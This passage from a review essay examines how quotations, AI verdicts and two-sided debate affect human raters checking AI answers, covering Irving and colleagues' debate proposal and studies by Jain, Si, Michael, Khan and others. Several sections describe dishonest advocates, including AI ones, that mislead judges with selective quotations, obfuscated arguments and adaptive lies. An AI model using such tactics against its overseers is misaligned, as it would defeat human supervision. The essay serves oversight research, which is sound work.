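An opponent helps most when one reply is decisive, as with the missing repairs, and helps less when the evidence is weak. In the example with ten passages, the opponent might answer one favourable passage with an unfavourable one. Such an exchange is possible with probability 0.893 whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The reply keeps the rater from becoming overconfident but does not help the rater judge whether the claim is true.

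Irving and colleagues propose that one side summarize all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. If a system states that seven of the ten passages favour its claim when only six do, the opponent can refute the count by producing a fourth unfavourable passage. An accurate count of seven to three would have a likelihood ratio of 4^4, or 256. Irving and colleagues are confident that this method works when considerations can be added up, but not that it works in general.

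The same approach could settle claims about totals. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and in each half of it. If her total is wrong, so is at least one of her counts for the halves, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then divides that half in two, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. Menick and colleagues' claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's plant articles contain the word "foam" could be checked in the same way. With 1,024 articles, ten halvings would lead to one article that a rater could search for the word. Both sides would have to count the articles correctly, and the rater would have to understand how the two sides divided the articles.

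Irving and colleagues tested selective evidence in a small experiment with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two players saw an image, and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They then took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. Like verified quotations, the pixels were genuine but selected. The judge was a neural network trained to recognize digits from random pixels, so it did not account for the players choosing which pixels to show.

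| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins, liar free to change digit | Honest player wins, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The columns are not fully comparable. With random pixels, the judge chose among ten digits, but when the liar had to commit to a digit, the judge chose only between the two digits named. On the other hand, the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. They did not test a liar who chose every pixel alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much adding an opponent improves on one-sided selection. The liar did much better when it could adapt its claim, which shows the value of fixing a claim before showing the evidence.

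Most successful lies were about 8s and 9s. The players could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest player could not disprove an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Quotations have the same limitation when the best evidence against a claim is the absence of something.

### Conditions for a useful opponent

The evidence must be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if neither side can reveal the coin. Software can guarantee that quotations are genuine. The opponent also needs access to the evidence that the first system left out, but two systems that rely on the same search engine may miss the same study.

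The two sides should be about equally capable, or the stronger may tell lies that the weaker cannot refute. Using copies of one system solves this, although the copies may share blind spots. The judge must also accept that refuting one of an opponent's points can be enough to win. Irving and colleagues worry that someone who has heard an emotionally powerful point will keep believing it after the other side shows that a different point is misleading.

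A refutation must also be short enough for the judge to follow. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano identified in 2020. A dishonest debater builds a long, complicated chain of reasoning, and the honest debater has no short, simple reply. A chain of genuine quotations could cause the same problem if the mistake lay in how the argument connected them.

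*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests asking judges for probabilities, so that they can express low confidence when a debate is confusing. In the worst case, judges could decide only when one side has given positive proof. This is safer, but it gives up some of the power of the original proposal because it would leave many true claims undecided, including those supported mainly by an opponent's failure to find a counterexample. Later work has not closed these gaps. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe, but its details are hypothetical and often depend on future research.

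### From ideal readers to real raters

The calculations assume that readers know how the other party selected the evidence and update their beliefs correctly, so they cannot show whether a real rater who sees one quotation would treat it as randomly chosen, discount it heavily or ignore it. Raters could also be too suspicious. A buyer who assumes the worst when a seller is silent can force a well-informed seller to disclose, but a rater who assumed the worst about missing evidence would reject true claims from a system that had run out of space. Researchers would need experiments with real raters to measure these responses and audits of real systems to find out how often each kind of misleading quotation occurs.

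The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 are also optimistic for some subjects. If people repeat a misconception more often than they correct it, a random passage might favour the false claim with probability 0.6 and the true one with probability 0.4. A passage favouring a claim then has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, so it should *lower* the rater's confidence in that claim. A rater who assumed that sources usually favour the truth would instead become more confident, and more independent passages of the same kind would make this mistake worse.

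Prior beliefs can affect real judges too. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion seems rather than by its logic. They cite evidence that people score higher on science tests when asked what is known rather than what they believe. The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure increases belief bias, which matters for raters who have only a few minutes for each answer. Irving and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, but this would not correct a bias that most of the judges share.

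## Controlled experiments on fact-checking accuracy and speed

Several research groups have tested how evidence affects human raters' accuracy and speed by having people check claims whose correct labels were already known, with and without an aid. The most detailed of these studies, by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used an AI fact-checking assistant and varied how much of its work raters could see, from plain search results to a finished verdict.

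### The sentences and the assistant

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that the Gemini app, then called Bard, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the reference label. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini's answer attributes the color to phosphorus and nitrogen, and the rater has to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae."

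Jain and colleagues built the assistant by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on demonstrations that people had written. It works in five steps.

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web repeatedly for text that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations from the search results.
4. It explains what the quotations show about each claim and gives a verdict on it.
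5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

If a sentence calls strawberries a good source of vitamin C, for example, the assistant splits it into two claims, that strawberries contain the vitamin and that they provide a large share of what people need. It then quotes one page that gives an adult's daily requirement as 40 mg and another that gives the vitamin C content of raw strawberries as 58.8 mg per 100 g.

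The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence. Software discarded outputs that broke the required format, for instance because a quotation did not occur word for word in the search results, and about 33 outputs remained on average. The most common verdict among these became the assistant's verdict, with

confidence = (outputs with the most common verdict) / (outputs that passed the format check).

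If 20 of 33 outputs label a sentence accurate, the assistant's verdict is "accurate", with 61% confidence. Assisted raters saw material from one of the outputs that agreed with this verdict, the one that a reward model scored highest.

The assistant's verdicts matched the reference labels for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowd workers. On the full set, a rater who copied the assistant would therefore be more accurate than one who worked alone. To find out where people could still contribute, Jain and colleagues selected the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these, while majority votes of unassisted raters were right on 71.3%. The main results concern these difficult sentences.

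### Ten ways of presenting the same work

Ten separate groups of about 72 raters took part. One group had no assistance. A second saw the assistant's searches and the results, and a third also saw the selected quotations, usually a couple of sentences long. Six groups saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. All raters could also search the web, so the experiment measures what each aid adds to ordinary research.

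| What raters saw | Correct, all 280 sentences | Correct where the assistant was right | Correct where the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | – | – |

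The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. A figure caption in the paper gives unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, which would reduce the gain from quotations to four points instead of six. The paper's appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the other results better because the assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences, and 0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 = 67.4.

Raters who saw quotations without a verdict did better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong. The quotations thus reduced underreliance without causing overreliance, perhaps because the assistant sometimes found useful passages even when its verdict was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped raters even more on sentences the assistant had judged correctly, but lowered their accuracy from 61.5% to below chance on sentences it had judged incorrectly. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so these raters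 did not score significantly higher overall than people working alone.

All of the aids made raters slower than the unassisted group. Search results alone slowed them the most, and quotations also slowed them considerably, perhaps because raters followed the links and read the pages. Across the ten groups, raters completed about 14 sentences an hour, taking a little over four minutes on each.

### How firm the result is

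The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% has a p-value of .023, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 2.3% of the time if quotations had no effect. But this was one of nine comparisons with the same unassisted group, and the paper mentions no correction for that. If none of the nine aids had worked and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this small would be

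1 − (1 − 0.023)^9 ≈ 19%.

The comparisons share a control group, so the 19% is approximate. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of comparisons, which gives about .0056 here. Neither the overall gain from quotations nor the gain on sentences that the assistant judged correctly (p = .009) meets that threshold.

When the assistant was wrong about a sentence, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict scored lower than unassisted raters (p < .001), whether or not they also saw its confidence. Quotations significantly outperformed only two of the other aids, the opposing outputs and the verdict with a confidence score. The experiment therefore gives stronger grounds for hiding a fallible assistant's verdict than for showing its quotations.

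Jain and colleagues also offered new raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unassisted raters got 68.9% right, and those shown quotations got 72.4%. This 3.5-point gain is in the same direction as before but too small to rule out chance (p = .348). Even with the bonus, raters who saw the assistant's verdicts relied on them too much and still did much worse than unassisted raters when the assistant was wrong. On this evidence, quotations most likely improve such raters' accuracy by a few percentage points, but the gain could be close to zero.

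### Combining people with the assistant

The 280 sentences mattered because of a plan to divide the work. The system accepts the assistant's verdict when its confidence is above 62% and otherwise takes a majority vote of human raters. The assistant was right on about 92.4% of the 1,638 sentences that it kept. If *h* is the accuracy of the human votes on the other 280, then

combined accuracy = (1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × *h*) / 1,918.

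The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate. Adding votes from unassisted raters, whose accuracy (*h*) was 71.3%, raised the total to 89.3%. In an additional round of ratings with quotations, *h* rose to 84.5% and the combined system reached 91.3%. Perfect raters could have raised it only to 93.5%, because raters never see the errors that the assistant makes with high confidence.

The difference between 89.3% and 91.3% does not isolate the effect of quotations. The unassisted votes came from the first wave of the study, while the additional round was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of its raters may already have had practice. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate the measured performance of a combined system.

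### When raters gain experience

A later wave compared assisted and unassisted raters from the same pool, who by then had more experience. Unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 difficult sentences they scored 74.1%, higher than the 73.3% that less experienced raters had reached with quotations.

Quotations no longer made a measurable difference to these raters. The combined system scored 90.5% with them and 90.3% without. Showing raters everything, including verdicts and confidence, now reduced their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). This result would remain significant after a correction for testing three aids in this wave.

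Practice is a plausible explanation. Raters who have learned to search well may find the same passages without help, so the assistant would add little beyond its opinion. The additional round fits this explanation, since raters who had quotations individually scored 75.1% on the difficult sentences, hardly better than the experienced raters did without quotations.

However, practice was not an assigned condition. Less capable raters may have left the pool between waves, and some of those who stayed had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Raters could also take part in more than one condition of the later wave, which may have obscured differences between them. Still, the result matters to developers who keep the same raters for months, because an aid that helps at first might later become useless or harmful.

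### Retrieved passages against written explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar trade-off in an earlier and much smaller experiment. In it, 80 crowd workers judged 20 claims each. The claims, half of them true, came from a game in which people write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players.

The study had five groups of 16 people, and its instructions discouraged all of them from searching the web. The first group saw only the claim. The second also saw the ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant. The third saw a short ChatGPT explanation, based on the same paragraphs, with a verdict on whether the claim was true. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against, and the fifth saw the paragraphs together with the single explanation. ChatGPT's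 verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

| What participants saw | Correct, all claims | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for and against | – | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | – | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

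Passages and explanations both improved overall accuracy, and both gains remained significant after a Bonferroni correction. Explanations took less than half as much time as passages. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, however, people who read its explanation were right only 35% of the time. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they do not seem to have noticed anything wrong. Some said that the explanation looked convincing because it quoted the passages, even when the quotation or the reasoning was faulty.

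People who caught a wrong explanation most often did so by noticing that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a chief justice of the United States, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx.

Some people who saw the passages next to ChatGPT's explanation used them to check it. When ChatGPT was wrong, this group was right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages and 35% for people who saw only the explanation, but neither difference was statistically significant. The group also took slightly longer than the passages-only group, so adding the explanation to the passages saved no time.

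These numbers are imprecise because the groups were small and each participant saw only four or five claims that ChatGPT had got wrong. Passages appeared to help on those claims, since people who had them were correct 54% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. Given the spread that Si and colleagues report, a 95% interval for that difference runs from about 13 points worse to 23 points better. They describe the drop from 49% with no help to 35% with explanations as significant, but a two-sided interval for it just includes zero. The 19-point gap between passages and explanations is somewhat clearer.

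The usefulness of the passages also depended on the search that found them. For 18.5% of the claims, the ten paragraphs lacked some of the evidence needed for a verdict, and people were less accurate on those claims. ChatGPT was also less accurate on them, at 67.6% compared with 80.4% on the other claims.

### "Use the prediction" or "do more research"

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gave participants easier access to the source text. The 208 participants saw a claim, an AI system's verdict, the system's certainty in it, and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Each person assessed eight claims, and the system was wrong about half of them.

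One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The system correctly judged this false, with 31% certainty. A participant who opened the first document could see that the claim misrepresented a quotation by leaving out its context. According to the original, a poorly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

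Warren and colleagues asked participants to imagine that they had to publish an assessment and to choose between using the AI system's prediction and doing more research. They chose this task because in trial sessions where people labeled claims as true or false, they read the documents and paid little attention to the system. Warren and colleagues also set a limit of five minutes per claim.

The new task measures reliance on the system rather than accuracy about the claim. Someone who sees a certainty of 31% and asks for more research has not made a mistake, even if the prediction is right. The clearest error is accepting a wrong prediction, which would mean publishing a wrong verdict. Although the documents were one click away, participants accepted 35.7% of incorrect predictions. They accepted 73.4% of correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some degree.

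Acceptance did not differ significantly between the three groups. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not increase overreliance when people can read the evidence. This doesn't contradict the finding that verdicts mislead raters, because all three groups saw a verdict. The experiment also cannot measure what the documents contributed, because all three groups had access to them.

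It does show that people will open evidence when it is close at hand. Sixty-four percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. But 83% of those without an explanation opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had one. An explanation appears to replace some of the reading, which is a risk when the explanation leaves something out.

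### Search results and lists of links

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested search results displayed beside an answer. They had three language models write a correct answer, a subtly false one and an obviously false one to each of 54 questions from TruthfulQA. The 560 participants rated nine answers on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). One group saw only the answer, a second also saw the top three Google results for the question, and a third ran the search themselves.

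| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | Correct answers | Subtly false answers | Obviously false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three fixed search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results of either kind lowered the ratings of false answers, as verifiable support should. Purely persuasive support would have raised them. The gap between correct and subtly false answers roughly doubled, from 0.32 points with no results to 0.62 with fixed results and 0.74 with a search. But participants who saw search results still rated subtly false answers above 3 on average, on the accurate side of the scale. Participants rated the answers rather than approving or rejecting them, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have approved the subtly false ones.

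The conditions favoured the participants. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer. The search also started from the question, so the results, unlike quotations a model finds to support its own answer, did not depend on the answer being judged.

Only people who searched for themselves rated correct answers higher. Nahar and colleagues checked whether these participants had simply found better pages, and they had not. The researchers suggest that people are suspicious of a system's evidence that it is right but accept its evidence that it is wrong. If so, a rater might underrate a correct answer even when its quotations fully support it.

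Many commercial chatbots offer only a list of links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such lists in a preregistered experiment, fixing the design and analysis before collecting data. Their 308 participants answered eight factual yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The answer came with or without an explanation, and with or without links.

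Explanations led participants to agree more with the system whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with correct answers by less, but they reduced agreement with wrong ones. According to Warren and colleagues, participants opened at least one link only 22–28% of the time, so reading the sources can account for only a limited part of any change in agreement. The rest would have to come from the presence of the links, perhaps because they remind people that they could check. The researchers chose links to good, accurate pages, which a deployed chatbot may not provide.

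In a preliminary study with 16 people, one question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if each square holds twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted its answer, then looked at the sources, discovered the mistake and worked out the right number. But in four of 30 cases in which participants consulted sources, they still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

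### Highlights and evidence from an agent's own work

An aid can also direct the reader's attention to text already on the screen. *HoT* (2025) describes "highlighted chain of thought", in which a language model marks the facts that its reasoning takes from the question, so the reader can trace a step of the answer back to the words it depends on. In the experiment, people judged 120 answers, half of them correct, either with the highlights or with the highlights removed.

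Highlights made people faster but also more likely to believe an answer, including when it was wrong. The researchers estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy on ordinary questions, because models answer most of those correctly. Highlights could lower accuracy on answers chosen for their difficulty, or on the errors that a rater most needs to catch.

*HANSEL* (2026) applies a related idea to web agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. Its software extracts evidence from what an agent did and lets users explore it while checking the result. Users were more efficient with the software, and their accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 75.0% without it. Accuracy was higher both when the agent was right (96.4% compared with 89.3%) and when it was wrong (67.9% compared with 60.7%). None of these differences was statistically significant. The percentages for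 right and wrong results are consistent with 28 trials in each category, which would make each gap a difference of two trials.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the experiments side by side. Arrows run from the condition without the aid to the condition with it.

| Study and design | Aid | Accuracy | Time | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: separate groups, 280 difficult sentences, web search allowed | Search results and quotations | 67.3% → 73.3% | Slower | 61.5% → 64.0%, not significant |
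| Same groups and sentences | Quotations with reasoning and verdicts | 67.3% → 69.8%, not significant | Slower | 61.5% → about 45% |
| Later wave, experienced raters | Search results and quotations | No significant change from 74.1% | – | – |
| Later wave, experienced raters | Full output with verdicts and confidence | 74.1% → 70.0% | – | – |
| Si and colleagues: five groups of 16, web search discouraged | Wikipedia passages | 59% → 73% | 2.5 minutes | 49% → 54%, very imprecise |
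| Same claims | ChatGPT's explanation | 59% → 74% | 1.0 minute | 49% → 35% |
| Warren and colleagues: three groups, all with evidence | Two types of explanation | Not measured; people accepted 73.4% of correct predictions | Five-minute limit | People accepted 35.7% of wrong predictions, with no significant difference between groups |
| Nahar and colleagues: three groups, ratings from 1 to 5 | Three fixed search results | Correct answers 3.98 → 3.99 | – | Subtly false answers 3.66 → 3.37 |
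| Kim and colleagues: each person saw all conditions | List of links | More agreement with correct answers | – | Less agreement with wrong answers |
| *HoT*: answers with and without markings | Highlights | Estimated gain on ordinary questions | Faster | More belief in wrong answers |
| *HANSEL*: each person used both versions | Evidence from the agent's work | 75.0% → 82.1%, not significant | More efficient | 60.7% → 67.9%, not significant |

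Much of the disagreement about the size of the benefit arises because studies differed in what people had without the aid. In Si and colleagues' study, people without the passages had almost nothing to go on, and adding the passages raised accuracy by 14 points. The DeepMind raters could already search the web, and they gained six points at most. This difference also helps to explain the conflicting results on speed. Extra material adds reading time if people still do their own research. It saves time if it replaces a search or guides them through a text they must read anyway, as with the symbolic references to table data described earlier, which cut checking time by 20%.

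The studies by Si and by Jain seem to disagree about verdicts. Explanations with a verdict did as well as passages overall in one, while verdicts cancelled out the benefit of quotations in the other. How often the AI was right can account for this. Let *q* be the share of items on which its verdict is correct. With the DeepMind figures, showing the verdict gives more correct ratings than showing quotations alone if

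86*q* + 45(1 − *q*) > 79.3*q* + 64(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above about 74%. The corresponding figures from Si and colleagues put the break-even point at about 70%. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time in their experiment, slightly above that point, so its explanations and the passages came out nearly level. On the 280 difficult sentences, the DeepMind assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, well below it. The calculation assumes that raters react in the same way to easy and difficult items, which is doubtful. It does agree with a further observation by Jain and colleagues, that some of the aids with verdicts did better than quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident.

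Highlights and quotations probably differ because a quotation from an outside page can contain a fact that contradicts the answer, while a highlight only connects the answer to words the reader already has. A highlight can therefore make faulty reasoning look well supported without adding any information that would expose the fault.

For raters whose judgments train a model, the last column of the table matters more than overall accuracy. If an aid raises average accuracy but leads everyone to the same mistake, collecting more ratings will not remove the error. The risk is greatest when a model attaches evidence to its own answer, because every false answer then comes with evidence presented in its support. Most of these experiments carried less of this risk. Si and Nahar used ordinary search programs that had no answer of their own to support, Kim's team picked accurate pages, and the DeepMind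 assistant looked for evidence on both sides.

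## Judging from quotations alone: reading-comprehension and debate experiments

To study evidence from a source with a stake in the verdict, researchers give a text to advocates (people or models assigned to convince a judge) and hide most or all of it from the judge. The judge then chooses between two answers using what the advocates choose to quote.

### Long stories with known answers

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. When the set was made, some readers tried the questions with unlimited time, and others had only 45 seconds to look through the text. For the later debate experiments, researchers chose questions that all of the untimed readers answered correctly and most of the timed readers answered incorrectly, so the answers are in the text but hard to find by skimming.

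*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, by Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University, explains why the text is hidden from judges. Researchers want to know whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, but they cannot score a test on questions that nobody can answer. They therefore create an artificial gap in access to information, though not in reasoning, by letting the advocates read a story that the judge has not read. The researchers hold the answer key. Using fiction keeps judges from relying on general knowledge. Before reading any arguments, the judges in this study put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. GopherCite's raters were in a similar position, since they saw one quotation and could not open the source page.

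### Excerpts helped and arguments did not

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for one of two answers, one right and one wrong. Each writer could use up to 500 characters of argument and one to three excerpts of at most 250 characters. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

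One question is what shows that Si, a space pilot, is humble. The right answer is that he doesn't realize people will treat him as a celebrity in the Kudos Room. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. To support this answer, a writer quoted the story's line that Si "would have preferred something a bit more tangible in the way of reward" and argued that he had no interest in symbols of prestige. The quotation is genuine, but it could equally mean that he wanted a better present.

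The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with both sides' excerpts, or with excerpts and arguments. Clicking on an excerpt took them to its place in the story. The paper reports accuracy separately for each reason the researchers had for choosing the wrong answer.

| Why the researchers chose the wrong answer | Story only | Story and excerpts | Story, excerpts and arguments |
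|---|---|---|---|
| It had fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Patient readers had found it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points in every row. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points, which Parrish and colleagues treat as no clear effect. Excerpts also cut the median judging time from 69 seconds to 54. They probably helped partly because a judge could click on one and read the sentences around it.

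When judges saw both arguments and excerpts, each additional excerpt made them 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it supported. An advocate for a wrong answer can also add excerpts, so a judge swayed by their number is responding to persuasive rather than verifiable support. In a survey of 91 judges, those who said they read the excerpts had been more accurate than those who did not, while reading the arguments made no difference to accuracy. Nearly a quarter had come to mistrust and ignore the arguments.

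The arguments may not have helped because they did not respond to each other. The two opposing outputs in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, which also failed to help raters, did not respond to each other either. A follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), therefore added a counter-argument to each argument, with further excerpts. It also gave judges far more time, up to five minutes for each of two judgments, and let them abstain. Abstaining paid off for judges who were less than 60% sure under the first payment scheme and less than 75% sure under the second. The table gives the results of the second judgment, made after the counter-arguments appeared.

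| Payment scheme and material | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60%: story and excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60%: arguments as well | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain below 75%: story and excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75%: arguments as well | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Among judges who did not abstain, neither the arguments nor the counter-arguments made a significant difference to accuracy. Poor writing probably doesn't explain this, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. When one answer was plainly false, its advocates sometimes lied or took facts out of context, while their opponents pointed to the relevant passage. Other questions, such as those about a story's mood, depended partly on interpretation, and both sides could make a fair case.

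One exchange from the follow-up study shows how quotations can settle a dispute. The question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some humans. The wrong answer was that it is delivering them to bounty hunters. Its advocate quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically require captives to be unharmed. The opponent correctly objected that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no excerpt can prove that. Another quotation, in which the ship explains that "My masters merely wish to question and examine you", was more useful.

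### When the judge cannot open the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. In their debates, two people argued for different answers in turns of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single advocate had twice the space and argued for the right answer half of the time. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which one rater evaluates one model that may be wrong.

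After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either stopped or asked for another round. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability of the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped immediately at 50% scored −1. Ignoring the cost of extra rounds, a judge who was 90% sure scored −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong, so the rule punished confident mistakes heavily.

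The 19 participants, most of them from the university's debating team, served as both advocates and judges. In half the conditions, GPT-4 replaced the human advocates, but the judges were always human.

| | Human debate | Human single advocate | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 single advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
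| New quoted characters per round, out of 500 | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
| Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotations | 3% | 2% | 35% | 26% |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Judges were ten points more accurate with two human advocates than with one (p = 0.04). The p-value assumes that sessions were independent, but several questions came from the same story and some questions appeared in more than one debate. The researchers also introduced the single-advocate condition four months after the debates began, when the group of participants had changed. They ran further checks to support the comparison, but the result alone is only moderately strong.

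Human advocates for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time when nobody opposed them. If exactly half of the single advocates argued for the wrong answer, an overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the advocate argued for the right one. The lack of an opponent therefore reduced accuracy almost entirely when the advocate argued for the wrong answer, which is when a rater most needs help.

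GPT-4 was much worse at deception. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges noticed its clumsy lies but were left in doubt when it was honest and unconvincing. GPT-4 is a 2023 model trained to be helpful and honest, so the result may not hold for later models.

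Judges assessed their own certainty poorly, which accuracy alone does not show. In three of the four conditions, their average score was below −1, so they would have scored higher by stopping immediately and answering 50%. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

### More quotation and less accuracy

Single human advocates quoted an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in debates, yet their judges were less accurate. A rater who judged a case's strength by how much genuine text it quoted would therefore have been misled. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone advocate has to quote heavily because the judge has no reason to trust anything else. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility when an opponent who has read the story does not refute it.

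When GPT-4 was the advocate, it supplied less than half as much new quoted text per round as people did and often repeated itself. Judges complained that they could not reliably get it to produce new quotations. A repeated quotation takes up space and looks like further support but gives the judge no new information. This may explain why GPT-4's debates lasted longer than human ones but brought judges no closer to the answer. On average, a round of human debate gave the judge 0.09 bits of information about the right answer, while a round of GPT-4 debate gave almost none.

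Khan and colleagues got better results from AI advocates with GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the model. The system generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a preference model rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the software labelled quotations as verified or unverified. The researchers selected 21 human judges from a group of 30, and those 21 made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

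| What the judge saw | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Single advocate | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The advantage of debate over a single advocate was clear when judges read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and barely significant when they could question the advocates (p = 0.048). This result makes the ten-point difference in the earlier study more credible, because it came from different judges and advocates. The test used only 47 questions, but in preliminary rounds with other questions and GPT-4 models, accuracy after reading a debate also stayed between 86% and 92%.

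Letting judges ask questions did not improve their accuracy in debates, but keeping only their confident verdicts did. When the researchers discarded every verdict with a confidence below 75%, 65% of the questions remained, and judges who had read debates were right on 94% of those. Combining up to six verdicts on the same question, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. The errors on these questions were therefore largely not shared, since adding more ratings cannot remove shared errors. It is unclear whether combining verdicts corrected for mistakes by individual judges or for weaknesses in individual debates.

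### The quotation that the judge needed and did not get

Both teams reviewed the sessions that ended in a wrong verdict and recorded the causes. The table shows only some of these causes, and a wrong verdict could have more than one, so the columns may not add up to 100%.

| Cause of wrong verdicts | Michael: debate | Khan: debate | Michael: single advocate | Khan: single advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
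| Advocate of the right answer used evidence poorly | 46% | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| Advocate of the right answer did not engage with the opponent's case | 21% | 26% | 0% | – |
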